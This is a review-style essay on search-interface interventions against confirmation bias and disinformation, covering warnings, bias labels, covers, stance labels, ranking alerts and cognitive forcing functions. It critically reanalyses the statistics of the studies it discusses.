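Web browsers once used small notices to warn of fraudulent websites, and most people ignored them. Browsers now block the page with a full-screen warning, which works much better. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the same change would help against disinformation, meaning false stories spread on purpose.

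Forty students searched Google for simple facts, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. Each student came across two warnings. Half of the students saw each warning as a line of text and an icon next to a search result. The other half saw a red page after clicking on the result and needed two more clicks to get past it.

| | Small notice | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to the flagged site | 33 of 40 times | 18 of 40 times |
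| Visited another source | 11 of 40 times | 23 of 40 times |

Of the 20 students shown the small notice, 13 didn't realise it was about disinformation. All 20 students shown the red page noticed it, but seven took it for a warning about a virus or some other threat and went back without reading the text.

In a second study, 238 people recruited online saw one of eight full-page warnings in each of two searches. They visited more than one source in 86 percent of the searches with a warning, compared with 19 percent of those without. The 86 percent is mostly due to people turning back at 84 percent of the warnings, because anyone who turned back had to open a different page to finish the task. In a search without a warning, the first page often contained the answer.

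The wording of the warnings did not detectably change what people did. One version had a skull and crossbones and only the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous." Another explained that the site contained misleading or false information and suggested looking for other sources. Liberal participants understood the detailed warning far better, with an average score of 1.41 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −1.94 for the vague one. Yet they visited another source 87 percent of the time with the detailed warning and 85 percent with the vague one. The detailed warning appeared to them only 39 times, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

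Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the interruption itself changed people's behaviour, since turning back took less effort than dealing with the warning. They did not test this directly, and a vague warning might instead work by frightening people. But if Kaiser and colleagues are right, a warning can inform people and also change what they do, without the information causing the change.

### When the labelled page may be true

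A confirmation bias label marks a page that agrees with the reader's view, whether or not the page is accurate. Suppose Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, finds an article correctly reporting that uniforms save parents money at her local school. The article gets a label because Marta agrees with it, but an opponent of uniforms would see the same article without one.

In one respect, this makes labelling easier. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* points out that professional fact-checkers may need hours or days to investigate a claim, so they can't check everything. A bias label only requires knowing which side the article and the reader are on. But the reader's side is personal information, which a fact-checker never needs.

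Success is also harder to define for these labels than for labels on misinformation. It is better if fewer people read a dangerous falsehood about vaccines, but that isn't necessarily true of an accurate article in favour of uniforms. Rieger and colleagues make this point in their 2024 article, writing that misinformation is a threat from outside, whereas a cognitive bias is part of how the reader thinks and can be useful. They add that the best mix of viewpoints depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who has never read a good case for their own opinion may need that more than another objection.

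The side effects found with misinformation labels could be worse here, because a system that labels agreeable articles will routinely label true ones, which fact-checkers do only by mistake. Marta might trust a sound article less because it has a label, and trust the opposing articles more because they have none. The gap between her ratings of the two sides would then shrink even though she hadn't weighed the arguments any better. Rieger and colleagues did not ask people how credible they found each article, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

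### The label, the cover and the button

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, introduced the design, which they call obfuscation with warning labels. It works like this:

1. The reader states a position on the topic before searching.
2. The page shows 12 results in random order, six on each side, and covers the four that agree most clearly with the reader. Two mildly agreeable results and all six opposing ones remain visible.
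3. Each cover carries a label that warns of confirmation bias and advises the reader to choose another result. It also links to Wikipedia's article on the subject.
4. A button reveals the result. By clicking it, the reader confirms that they are aware of the risk.
5. The result appears below the label, and the reader can open it as usual.

Three crowd workers had rated each article's position beforehand, and the researchers used the middle rating. A real search engine would need software to rate the articles and a way to work out the reader's view, and it would sometimes get these wrong. To test the effect of such mistakes, the researchers gave another group a page with labels and covers on four random results.

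### Covers that people skipped

In the first experiment, the average selection score (the share of clicks that went to agreeable results) was 0.58 on a normal page. It dropped to 0.34 when labels and covers were on agreeable results, but was still 0.55 when they were on random ones. The type of page had a medium to large effect on the score (f = 0.35). People opened about the same number of results on all three pages, so those with covers on agreeable results replaced an average of about 0.8 of an article from their own side with opposing ones.

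The 2021 paper reports 328 participants for this experiment, but the 2024 article reports 282. The 328 include everyone who opened a result or marked one as worth sharing. The 2024 article excludes 46 of them who marked results without opening any, because they have no selection score. Both papers base their click figures on the same 282 people.

Participants marked the results they found particularly relevant and informative and would forward to a relative who was forming an opinion. On the normal page, 66 percent of the marked results supported the participant's view, a larger share than among the results participants opened. When agreeable results were labeled and covered, the share was 47 percent. The lower share could reflect fairer judgment, but the covers could also explain it, because about half of the participants marked results while the covers were still in place, and people rarely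 recommend articles they can't see.

The other half marked results on a separate page that kept the labels but not the covers. Labelled results received 21 percent of the marks there, compared with 12 percent when the covers stayed on. That was still below their one-third share of the page, so people still avoided them, though less strongly.

The covers could explain the whole drop in the selection score even if nobody read the labels. With four agreeable results covered, only two of the eight visible results agree with the reader, so someone who picks at random from the visible ones will score 0.25 on average. In the experiment, about 10 percent of clicks went to covered results. If agreeable results received 34 percent of all clicks, the visible agreeable ones received about 24 percent. That is 27 percent of the clicks on visible results, close to the 25 percent expected from random picking.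 A blank cover might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

The page with random covers is further evidence that the warning did not make people reflect on their habits. Readers of that page saw the same text about confirmation bias, in the same number of places. If the text had made them wary of their preferences, they should have opened fewer agreeable articles, but their score of 0.55 was barely lower than the normal page's 0.58. A warning may, however, affect only how people treat the result it is attached to.

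### Labels without covers

To separate the two parts of the design, Rieger and colleagues ran a second experiment with 307 people and a new selection of articles. They added two pages with labels but no covers, one with the labels on agreeable results and one with them on random results. The average selection scores were:

| Page | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.58 | 0.53 |
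| Labels and covers on agreeable results | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Labels and covers on random results | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Labels alone on agreeable results | not tested | 0.41 |

The researchers conclude from the score of 0.41 that a label alone encourages people to choose fewer agreeable results. They may well be right, but they don't report a significance test comparing the labeled page with the normal one. The difference is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.22. This difference would be significant if the experiment had compared only these two pages, but probably not under the stricter test the researchers used to compare all five.

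The difference between 0.41 and 0.34 is even less certain. By this measure, the experiment doesn't show that adding covers to the labels achieves anything.

Covers halved the labelled results' share of clicks, from 24 percent when the results were visible to 12 percent when they were hidden (p < 0.001). Both figures combine pages that labelled agreeable results with pages that labelled random ones.

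Attitude change did not differ detectably between the five pages (p = 0.18), which is less surprising because attitudes weakened even among people who opened no articles. The labels didn't detectably improve people's awareness of their own bias either. After the search, participants estimated how far the articles they had opened supported their view, and the researchers compared these estimates with the clicks. In the first experiment, people whose agreeable results were covered seemed to overestimate how one-sided they had been, but the second experiment tested this and found no difference between pages. If the labels had worked by making people think about their choices, one might expect them to affect how well people could describe those choices.

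### More opposing articles than balance requires

In the second experiment, the normal page was closest to an even split, at 0.53. The page with labels alone was 0.09 away from an even split and the page with labels and covers was 0.16 away, both in the direction of opposing articles. On average, the two designs replaced a slight preference for agreeable articles with a larger preference for opposing ones. These averages don't show whether each person read both sides, since a group in which half of the people read only one side and half only the other would also score 0.5.

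Covering fewer results would reduce this problem. If readers skip the covers and otherwise pick at random, covering *k* of the six agreeable results gives an average score of

(6 − *k*) ÷ (12 − *k*)

which is 0.25 for four covers and 0.40 for two. Readers of the first experiment's normal page were not quite picking at random, since they preferred agreeable results by about 1.4 to 1. One or two covers would have been enough to offset that.

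The extra opposing articles may still be useful, because people with strong opinions often already know the arguments for their own side and may not need an even split in one search. The researchers found no connection between how much participants said they knew about the topic and what they clicked on, but people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

### The argument that hiding is manipulation

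Rieger and colleagues recommend labeling results but advise against hiding them. Hiding results reduced clicks on them even when the system had chosen them at random, which made some labels wrong. Labels alone seemed to reduce clicks only when they were on agreeable results. The researchers infer that people who could see the results noticed and ignored wrong labels, while people whose results were hidden did whatever took the least effort.

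On this view, a cover makes the reader's choice for them instead of supporting it as a label does. Whoever controlled the covers could also use them for other purposes. A search company, for example, could cover articles that criticise it. The researchers had justified this risk by assuming that readers would be too busy searching to think about a label as well. Since labels alone appeared to work, they now see no good reason to take the risk.

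The evidence that labels depend on being correct, while covers do not, is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The claim requires a statistical interaction between the two factors, which had a p-value of 0.02. The researchers were testing ten hypotheses and had set a threshold of 0.005, so by their own standard they did not find the interaction. The stricter threshold is sensible, because ten independent tests of effects that don't exist have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower. But the researchers had predicted this pattern before collecting the data, so it deserves a larger study.

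Even if the pattern is real, people whose results were covered may not have been careless. If Marta sees the label on an article called "Why uniforms fail pupils", she can tell at once that the label is wrong, but if a cover hides the title, she has to click the button to find out. This is a better objection to hiding results than the one about effort, because it applies to careful readers too. A simple change would be to leave the title visible and cover only the rest of the result. If people then stopped avoiding wrongly labelled results, the missing information was the problem; if they didn't, it was probably the extra click.

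The researchers also note that 56 percent of people with covers never clicked the button, and they take this as a sign that many ignored the labels. But the label advises people to choose another result, so someone who read it and followed the advice wouldn't click the button either. Asking people what the label said or tracking their eyes would have shown who had read it.

Among people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, 68 percent never clicked the button, compared with 47 percent of high scorers. This fits the idea that low scorers skipped the covers without thinking. However, the planned test of whether they clicked on fewer buttons also missed the significance threshold (p = 0.014).

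When the covers were on random results, 65 percent of people left them all in place, compared with 48 percent when they were on agreeable results. This may be because covering the agreeable results left only two mild articles from the reader's own side visible, so anyone who wanted more had to click. People can't have known that the random covers were on the wrong results, because the covers looked the same in both groups. With 62 people in each group, the difference could also be chance.

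### Who was left in the analysis

Another weakness of both experiments is that the researchers excluded more than a quarter of the people they recruited. In the first, they recruited 510 people and excluded 80 for spending less than a minute on the results page and another 57 for opening no results. In the second, they recruited 481 and excluded 88 and 53 for the same reasons.

The researchers had planned these exclusions in advance, and the time limit was reasonable because some crowd workers rush through tasks to get paid. But people had already seen their assigned page when they left or decided not to click, so the page may have influenced who remained. If the covers annoyed readers who wanted articles from their own side, and some of them gave up, the people left in that group would look less biased even though nobody had changed their behaviour.

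The researchers don't report how many people they excluded from each page, so it is hard to check for this. The group sizes are somewhat reassuring, since they show no sign that covers drove more people away. In the first experiment, 102 and 100 people remained in the two groups with covers and 80 in the group with the normal page. In the second, the groups with covers and the group with the normal page were almost the same size. The kinds of people who left could still have differed between groups.

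In ordinary searching, many people glance at a results page and leave within a minute. Because of the exclusions, these experiments also can't show how labels or covers would affect them.

### Autonomy and consent

Some people will object to hiding results even if it leaves readers better informed. Adults are entitled to decide what to read, and people who skip a hidden result never find out what they missed. The 2021 paper also raises the concern that the method counters one cognitive bias by exploiting others.

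Labels alone can also draw this objection. One student in Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory study found even the small notice paternalistic because it directed people to some results over others. Another participant complained that such warnings "should not make it harder to access the site", but that applies only to covers.

The best reply to the objection that hiding results reduces autonomy is that users can consent to it. Someone who sets an app to block social media during working hours hasn't lost any autonomy, because the app helps them do what they decided to do. A reader who knows she tends to open agreeable articles could choose to have them covered for the same reason. Rieger and colleagues proposed four conditions in 2021: designers should hide results only for the user's benefit, ask for consent and let the user withdraw it, explain why each result is hidden, and provide an easy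 way to correct mistakes.

These conditions answer much of the objection, but how well they do so depends on how the covers are implemented. If a company turns the covers on for everyone and treats continued use as agreement, most people will not have made a decision. A reader who agrees to covers in general still hasn't agreed to each one, and she can't spot a wrong one unless some of the result is visible. A voluntary tool may also miss the people it is meant for, because the readers most likely to turn it on are probably the diversity-seekers Munson and Resnick described.

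Users must also consent to the use of their personal information. A search engine needs data on a user's opinions to decide which results to cover, and the 2021 paper warns that collecting and storing sensitive opinions, such as political beliefs, conflicts with European data protection law. The researchers suggest using only the current search session, for example by adding covers after someone has opened several articles on the same side. This avoids storing a profile, but the system will sometimes misjudge people. For example, a student who read the case against uniforms last week and is reading the case for them today would look biased.

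In 2021, the researchers were willing to accept hiding results under strict conditions. By 2024, they thought designers should avoid it and suggested alternatives such as stance labels, which show the side an article takes without advising against it. Rieger's doctoral dissertation, *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics* (2024), places both experiments in a part about guiding people's searches. The next part is about empowering searchers and focuses on intellectual humility, the ability to recognise that one's beliefs could be wrong.

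The click data alone are too uncertain to justify this change of mind. The better reason to prefer labels is that a reader can see when a label is wrong and open the article anyway, but if an article is hidden by mistake, she may miss it without knowing it was there.

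## Labels that tell readers which side a source takes

Rieger and colleagues suggested stance labels, which mark each search result as supporting, opposing or neutral, as an alternative to hiding results. Unlike a warning about confirmation bias, a stance label describes the article rather than a risk to the reader, so a search engine can add it without data on the user's opinions.

If Marta, the supporter of school uniforms, sees "against" next to a result, she can open it to find out what opponents think, or skip it because she doesn't want to know. If the result had no label, she might have opened it without knowing which side it took. The label can therefore reduce selection bias in a curious reader and increase it in a challenge-averse one.

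### Measuring the diversity of clicks

The two main experiments on stance labels measure selection with the Shannon index, the same kind of formula as ConsiderIt's score for diverse appeal:

click diversity = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of a person's clicks that went to one kind of result (against, neutral or in favour). The formula sums over the three kinds, leaving out any that received no clicks. If Marta opens one neutral article and three in favour, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, and her score is 0.347 + 0.216, or about 0.56. Scores range from 0, for someone who opens only one kind of result, to about 1.10, for someone who opens all three equally often.

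This index doesn't depend on what the reader believes. Marta would also score 0.56 if she opened one neutral article and three against uniforms. The index treats neutral articles as a third side, so two articles in favour and two neutral ones score 0.69, the same as two in favour and two against. Four neutral articles score 0, even if each sets out the arguments for and against uniforms. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone read more of the opposing case.

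### Labels with and without explanations

Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, tested labels that software had assigned. The 203 participants held strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. They imagined that a friend had talked passionately about the topic over dinner, and then searched for more information.

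One group saw ordinary results. Another saw a coloured label on each result and an overview of all the labels at the side of the page. A third group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the software's decision.

The researchers also varied the ranking. The first four results all opposed the participant's view on the biased page and were all neutral on the balanced page. On both pages, the remaining six results included two that supported the view, two that opposed it and two that were neutral.

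Wu and colleagues tested three hypotheses:

- **A biased ranking lowers click diversity.** The results did not support this. Diversity was somewhat higher on the biased pages, but the difference missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.027, against a threshold of 0.017).
- **Labels raise click diversity, with or without explanations.** The results supported this (p < 0.001, f = 0.28, a medium effect). On balanced pages, the average was 0.24 without labels, 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and explanations. Explanations had no detectable benefit beyond that of the labels (p = 0.72).
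- **Labels make people less susceptible to a biased ranking.** There was no evidence for this (p = 0.14). The paper gives an effect size of f = 0.02, but its other figures imply about 0.14, so a small effect is still possible.

Much of the increase in diversity seems to come from readers skipping neutral articles. People with the plain balanced page often clicked on the neutral results at the top, which kept their scores low. People with labels could see that these results were neutral and move on to articles that took a side. The paper doesn't report whether those articles took the reader's own side or the other one, so the higher score can't show that labels reduced selection bias.

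Labels had no detectable effect on attitudes. On a seven-point scale, attitudes moved by an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points in every group, with or without labels. Participants started at one end of the scale, so they could only move towards the middle.

### A second test, and people who clicked on nothing

In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) repeated the test with 257 people, using the same topics and dinner scenario. They suspected that the fixed rankings had affected the earlier results, so they made 40 rankings for each level of bias, using a numerical measure of how far a ranking leans to one side. The biased rankings again leaned against the participant's view.

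| Question | Wu and colleagues | Cau and Tintarev |
|---|---|---|
| Does a biased ranking lower click diversity? | No, it was somewhat higher (not significant) | Yes, 0.28 compared with 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Do labels raise it? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Unclear, 0.43 compared with 0.32 (p = 0.026, threshold 0.006) |
| Do labels weaken the effect of a biased ranking? | No evidence (p = 0.14) | No evidence (p = 0.17) |

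The disagreement about biased rankings is probably because the two studies balanced their results differently. In the 2023 study, six of the ten results on the first balanced page were neutral, so people who clicked near the top tended to get low scores. The later study mixed the three kinds of results more thoroughly.

The two studies' findings on labels are closer than they look, because Cau and Tintarev's average includes 49 people (19 percent) who opened no results, whereas Wu and colleagues excluded such people. When Cau and Tintarev excluded them too, the effect of labels passed the threshold (f = 0.20). They did this after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence, but both studies point to a small or medium increase in diversity.

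Cau and Tintarev also report that, with labels, people opened more articles that agreed with them and fewer neutral ones. Suppose someone would open two neutral and two opposing articles on a page without labels, for a score of 0.69. If labels lead her to replace one neutral article with one that agrees with her, her score rises to 1.04, although she still opens only two opposing articles.

Looking for articles they agree with can make people's reading more balanced if most articles on the page oppose their views, but would make it less balanced if most support them, as personalised results might. Neither study tested a page that favoured the reader's views.

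Cau and Tintarev suggest that the 49 people who opened nothing may have experienced a backfire effect, in which people reject information because it challenges them. About 65 percent of them had seen a biased page (roughly 32 people, compared with 17 who had not), and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 5 percent of the time. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, where the pages were balanced, about 13 percent of those who stayed for at least a minute also opened nothing. Some people may just have wanted to finish a paid task. The labels don't seem to have driven people away, since more of the 49 came from the biased page without labels (37 percent) than from the one with them (28 percent).

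### What wrong labels would do

Both studies showed only results that the software had labelled correctly, but a real search engine would mislabel some. The software in the 2023 study had a macro F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. For each label, F1 combines how often the software is right when it uses the label with how many of the articles that should have the label get it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the three labels.

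Software can get a score like this even when most of its labels for the rarest view are wrong. In the researchers' data on intellectual property rights, about 72 percent of results were in favour, 18 percent neutral and 10 percent against. Suppose software labels 80 percent of each kind correctly and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, which also gives a macro F1 of 0.72. Out of 100 results, it correctly labels eight of the ten opposing articles "against", but it also gives that label to about seven articles in favour and two neutral ones. Only eight of the 17 "against" labels are right, compared with about 95 percent of the "in favour" labels.

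A supporter looking for the other side would therefore pick the wrong article more than half the time. She would discover the mistake when she read it, but a reader who uses labels to avoid opposing articles would never find out that some of those she skipped agreed with her. Newer language models probably make fewer errors, but any that remain will still make labels for the rarer view the least reliable.

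A correct label can still mislead readers. For example, an essay that weighs both sides carefully and ends up supporting uniforms gets the same "in favour" label as an advertisement from a uniform company.

### Opponents who only partly disagree

A label can also show how strongly an author disagrees. *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions* (Liao, 2016) describes a series of experiments on such labels from doctoral research. In one, 32 people browsed comments on six controversial topics. Half saw a coloured bar beside each commenter's name, showing which side the person took and whether the position was moderate or extreme. A moderate commenter might, for example, accept advertisements for prescription drugs if they are honest about side effects.

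Liao measured selective exposure (another name for selection bias) by subtracting the number of opposing commenters a person opened from the number of agreeing ones. The bars lowered this difference by about 0.5 per topic. Swapping one agreeing commenter for an opposing one lowers it by 2, so the effect equals about one swap every four topics.

The effect depended on people's "accuracy motivation", which Liao measured by asking how interested they were in a topic and how much they wanted to know the truth about it. The bars reduced selection bias among people with high motivation, mainly because they opened more comments from moderate opponents. The bars made little difference to people with low motivation, who showed less interest in moderate opponents. Liao suggests that this group wanted to spend little effort on the topic and so had no use for detailed arguments.

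People who saw the bars also judged moderate opponents to be closer to their own position, and those with extreme views disagreed with these opponents less. Some of this may be because people were repeating the label, since the bars also moved their ratings of commenters' positions closer to those shown. Highly motivated people who saw the bars could list more new arguments for the other side afterwards, which is a better sign of learning. Liao found no significant effect on attitudes.

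Each group had only 16 people, and the findings depend on differences between subgroups, so they need to be tested in a larger study. Liao also measured motivation rather than changing it, so highly motivated people may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already knew. Still, the pattern fits Hart and colleagues' finding that people choose opposing material when they have a use for it.

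### Expertise stars and topic labels

In another experiment, with 76 people, Liao added randomly assigned stars that supposedly showed how other users had rated each commenter's expertise. When people saw both stars and position bars, they showed less selection bias among highly rated commenters but more among those with low ratings. They cared more about expertise when choosing commenters who disagreed with them than when choosing those who agreed. Unlike the bars in the earlier experiment, this combination showed no sign of working better for people who were highly motivated to be accurate.

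People agreed more with commenters who had many expertise stars and thought them more knowledgeable, although their comments were no better. They also rated commenters they agreed with as more expert than opposing ones with similar stars. Expertise stars can therefore lead people to read opposing views without making them judge those views fairly, and inaccurate stars can mislead them about both sides.

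An aspect indicator shows which part of a question a comment addresses. Liao, Fu and Mamidi (2015), in *It Is All About Perspective*, proposed these indicators to reduce selective exposure. Liao's dissertation describes an experiment in which 67 people chose between medicines. A story about a friend's bad experience gave participants a reason to doubt either a medicine's effectiveness or its safety. They then read patients' comments, and half the participants saw labels showing whether each comment was about effectiveness or side effects.

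Liao hoped that people who doubted a medicine's effectiveness would at least read a balanced set of comments about its side effects. For serious diseases, the labels reduced selection bias in comments about side effects but increased it in comments about effectiveness. Overall selection bias did not detectably change. The labels seem to have helped people find the comments that confirmed their main worry.

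Among people who doubted the effectiveness of a medicine for a serious disease, those who saw the labels were less inclined to recommend switching to the alternative. When the story was about side effects instead, the labels did not make people's reading about effectiveness more balanced. Liao suggests that people considered effectiveness too important to read about with an open mind.

### Alerts that a whole ranking is biased

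Labels on individual results may not help someone who reads only the first few, if those all take the same side. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested an alert about the whole ranking. SEME is a shift in people's opinions towards the side that a ranking puts first.

The 3,600 participants, mostly Americans, read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. They said which one they would vote for, used a made-up search engine, and then chose again. Everyone had access to the same 30 results, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages for the two sides alternate.

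Epstein and colleagues measured the percentage increase in votes for the candidate the ranking favoured. If 100 people would vote for that candidate before searching and 139 would afterwards, the increase is 39 percent.

| Search page | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | People who mentioned the bias |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner naming the favoured candidate | 22.1% | 21.5% |
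| Banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The banner therefore removed about 43 percent of the effect, and the banner with marks removed about 65 percent. The marks are in effect stance labels, and people seem to have used them to find results favoring the other candidate. Clicks and reading time rose sharply at the 16th result, where the marks switched from one candidate to the other.

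These participants had little reason to avoid either candidate, because most couldn't vote in the election and their average familiarity with Miliband was only 2.8 out of 10. Someone who already supports Cameron might use the same marks to stay with the results that favour him. The experiment shows that alerts can protect fairly uncommitted people from a biased ranking, which is a different problem from confirmation bias.

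A smaller shift in votes doesn't prove better judgment either. More people moved away from the favoured candidate with the detailed alert than with no alert, perhaps because they resented an attempt to influence them. Some may have distrusted the first results without weighing their content.

Epstein and colleagues found that only alternating the results prevented the effect completely. Alternation doesn't depend on readers noticing or understanding anything. It suits an election between two candidates, but on a factual question it has the same drawback as the second window for investors, which showed equal numbers for both sides regardless of the evidence. An alert triggered by unequal numbers has the same problem, because it would flag a ranking that accurately reflected one-sided evidence.

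### A score for how complete the results are

Khanna (2025), in *Knowing Unknowns in an Age of Information Overload*, tried to avoid deciding what the sides are. The search page displays a score for how well the results seen so far represent everything the search returned. Software turns the text of each result into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then adds up the vectors of the results seen and compares the total with the sum for all the results:

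completeness = cosine of the angle between the two sums

The score is 1 when the two sums point in the same direction. It measures similarity of text rather than stance, so it can fall when a reader sees an opposing article. Suppose a search returns eight articles in favour of uniforms, all with the vector (1, 0), and two against, both with the vector (0, 1). The total is (8, 2). A reader who has seen one article in favour scores 0.97. If she then reads one against, her score drops to 0.86, because half of her reading is now against uniforms, compared with a fifth of the full set. Real vectors have far more dimensions and don't separate the sides so neatly, and Khanna's full formula can give some websites more weight, but a high score could still hide the absence of a minority view.

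Khanna tested the design by randomly assigning 876 American adults to search with or without the score for 30 minutes, on topics such as abortion and gun laws. On average, the lowest result people clicked was 6.14 places further down the list if they saw the score (p < 0.001), but they didn't open significantly more results (p = 0.31). The study didn't classify results by stance, so it is unknown whether the lower-ranked articles challenged the views of the people who opened them.

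Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire on open-minded thinking. Those who had seen the score were less likely to agree, for example, that people should disregard evidence against their established beliefs (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.003). Their overall open-mindedness was not significantly higher (0.08 standard deviations, p = 0.21). The questionnaire measures how people think they should treat evidence. Khanna did not test whether participants judged the articles more fairly or changed their minds about abortion or guns.

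## Cognitive forcing functions: making the reader stop and think

A cognitive forcing function stops people from continuing until they have done something, such as waiting, committing to an answer or typing a reason. By contrast, someone in a hurry can ignore a stance label, an alert or a completeness score and still use the search page as usual. The idea comes from medicine, and most of the evidence for it in software comes from studies of people taking advice from AI systems, not of people reading about debated topics.

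### Rules for doctors in a hurry

In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry blamed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments on faulty thinking and considered them highly preventable. He proposed metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as the remedy. Doctors who know where their judgment tends to go wrong can develop rules to stop those errors. For example, a doctor who finds one broken bone on an X-ray may stop looking and miss another. A rule such as "after the first fracture, search for a second" prompts the doctor to keep looking.

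A busy doctor can forget a rule like this, so hospitals also use checklists and compulsory "time-outs" before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, define cognitive forcing functions as interventions at the moment of decision that disrupt quick, intuitive reasoning and so make a person think analytically. They contrast these with education, which teaches people about biases in advance, and cite studies in which interruptions improved diagnosis more than education did. There is only poor evidence that teaching doctors forcing rules reduces their errors.

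Software can make a reader wait 30 seconds or type ten words, but it can't make her think. She can read past a warning without even stopping. A covered search result falls between a forced wait and a warning, because it stops only the readers who want to see that result and have to press "show".

### Three ways to hold back advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour was. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. On a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, it might suggest replacing the carrots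 instead of the rice.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. The three forcing designs held the advice back:

- **Decide first:** people gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
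- **Ask:** the advice stayed hidden unless people clicked a button to see it.

The last of these hardly forces people to think, since they could answer without clicking the button. Buçinca and colleagues call it a light form of cognitive forcing.

The analysis covered 199 American crowd workers, each of whom used two designs chosen at random. The main question was how often they followed the AI when it was wrong, which researchers call overreliance. For the first choice, which ingredient to remove, the results on those questions were:

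| Answer when the AI was wrong | Advice shown immediately | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong answer | 27% | 26% |

People who had no AI got 49 percent of the same questions right. Bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points, and holding it back recovered 19 of them, a little under half. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably. Measured over the whole decision, including the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

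Across all the questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy. People chose the right ingredient to remove 57 percent of the time with the forcing designs and 56 percent without them. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 percent to about 67 percent when the AI was right. People seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

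### Who liked the designs, and who gained

The paper's abstract reports a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at an average of 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust in the AI at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 versus 2.64), but they still preferred them to working without AI (3.13).

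The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. But these correlations could appear even if all the designs were equally popular, because a trusting person is likely both to rate an AI highly and to follow its wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants into halves by need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). Forcing reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 percent in the high half and from 50 to 37 percent in the low half, where the drop was not significant. They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking and could widen the gap between the two groups.

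That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't settle it. When the AI was wrong, both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 percent in the high half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low half. The contrast is clearer for the whole decision, where accuracy rose from 2 to 11 percent in the high half and only from 3 to 6 percent in the low half. Even there, the gains differ by only about one and a half standard errors.

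The people who gained most from the forcing designs, the half with the higher need for cognition, also liked them less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while neither rating changed significantly in the other half. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition might therefore accept stricter designs and benefit from them. The researchers also propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision a lot.

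### Later tests with AI advice

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, describes forcing as more reliable than explanations in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

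The same paper cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Forcing functions may also depend on how easy the answer is to check. Anyone can look at a photograph again and notice the rice, but a person who pauses over a psychiatric risk score may have no easy way to check it. An article about school uniforms is probably also harder to check than a photograph.

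*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to writing with AI help, and warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and lower performance and trust. It also describes the 2021 experiment as one that made users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but the three designs in that experiment only gave people time or an opportunity to think, without directing them to consider anything in particular.

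### From bad advice to one's own opinion

In the meal task, the error came from a bad suggestion, which the software could keep off the screen while participants made up their minds. Participants also had no stake in whether the rice or the carrots contained more carbohydrate. On a search page, Marta's own opinion in favor of school uniforms may mislead her, and no design can hide that opinion from her while she decides what to open.

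Having people decide first may even do harm. In the meal task, it gave them their own answer to compare with the AI's. With a debated topic, readers would commit to a position before reading anything, and Festinger thought commitment made people look for support for their position.

Forcing also helps only if a person's slower judgment is better than the quick one. It was better in the meal task, since people without advice found the right ingredient about half the time. A pause might also help Marta if she clicks on agreeable articles out of habit, but if she clicks on them because she wants to be right about uniforms, it gives her more time to think of objections to the other side. Schwind and Buder's work suggests that this can happen, since their knowledgeable readers opened more opposing arguments but still judged them harshly.

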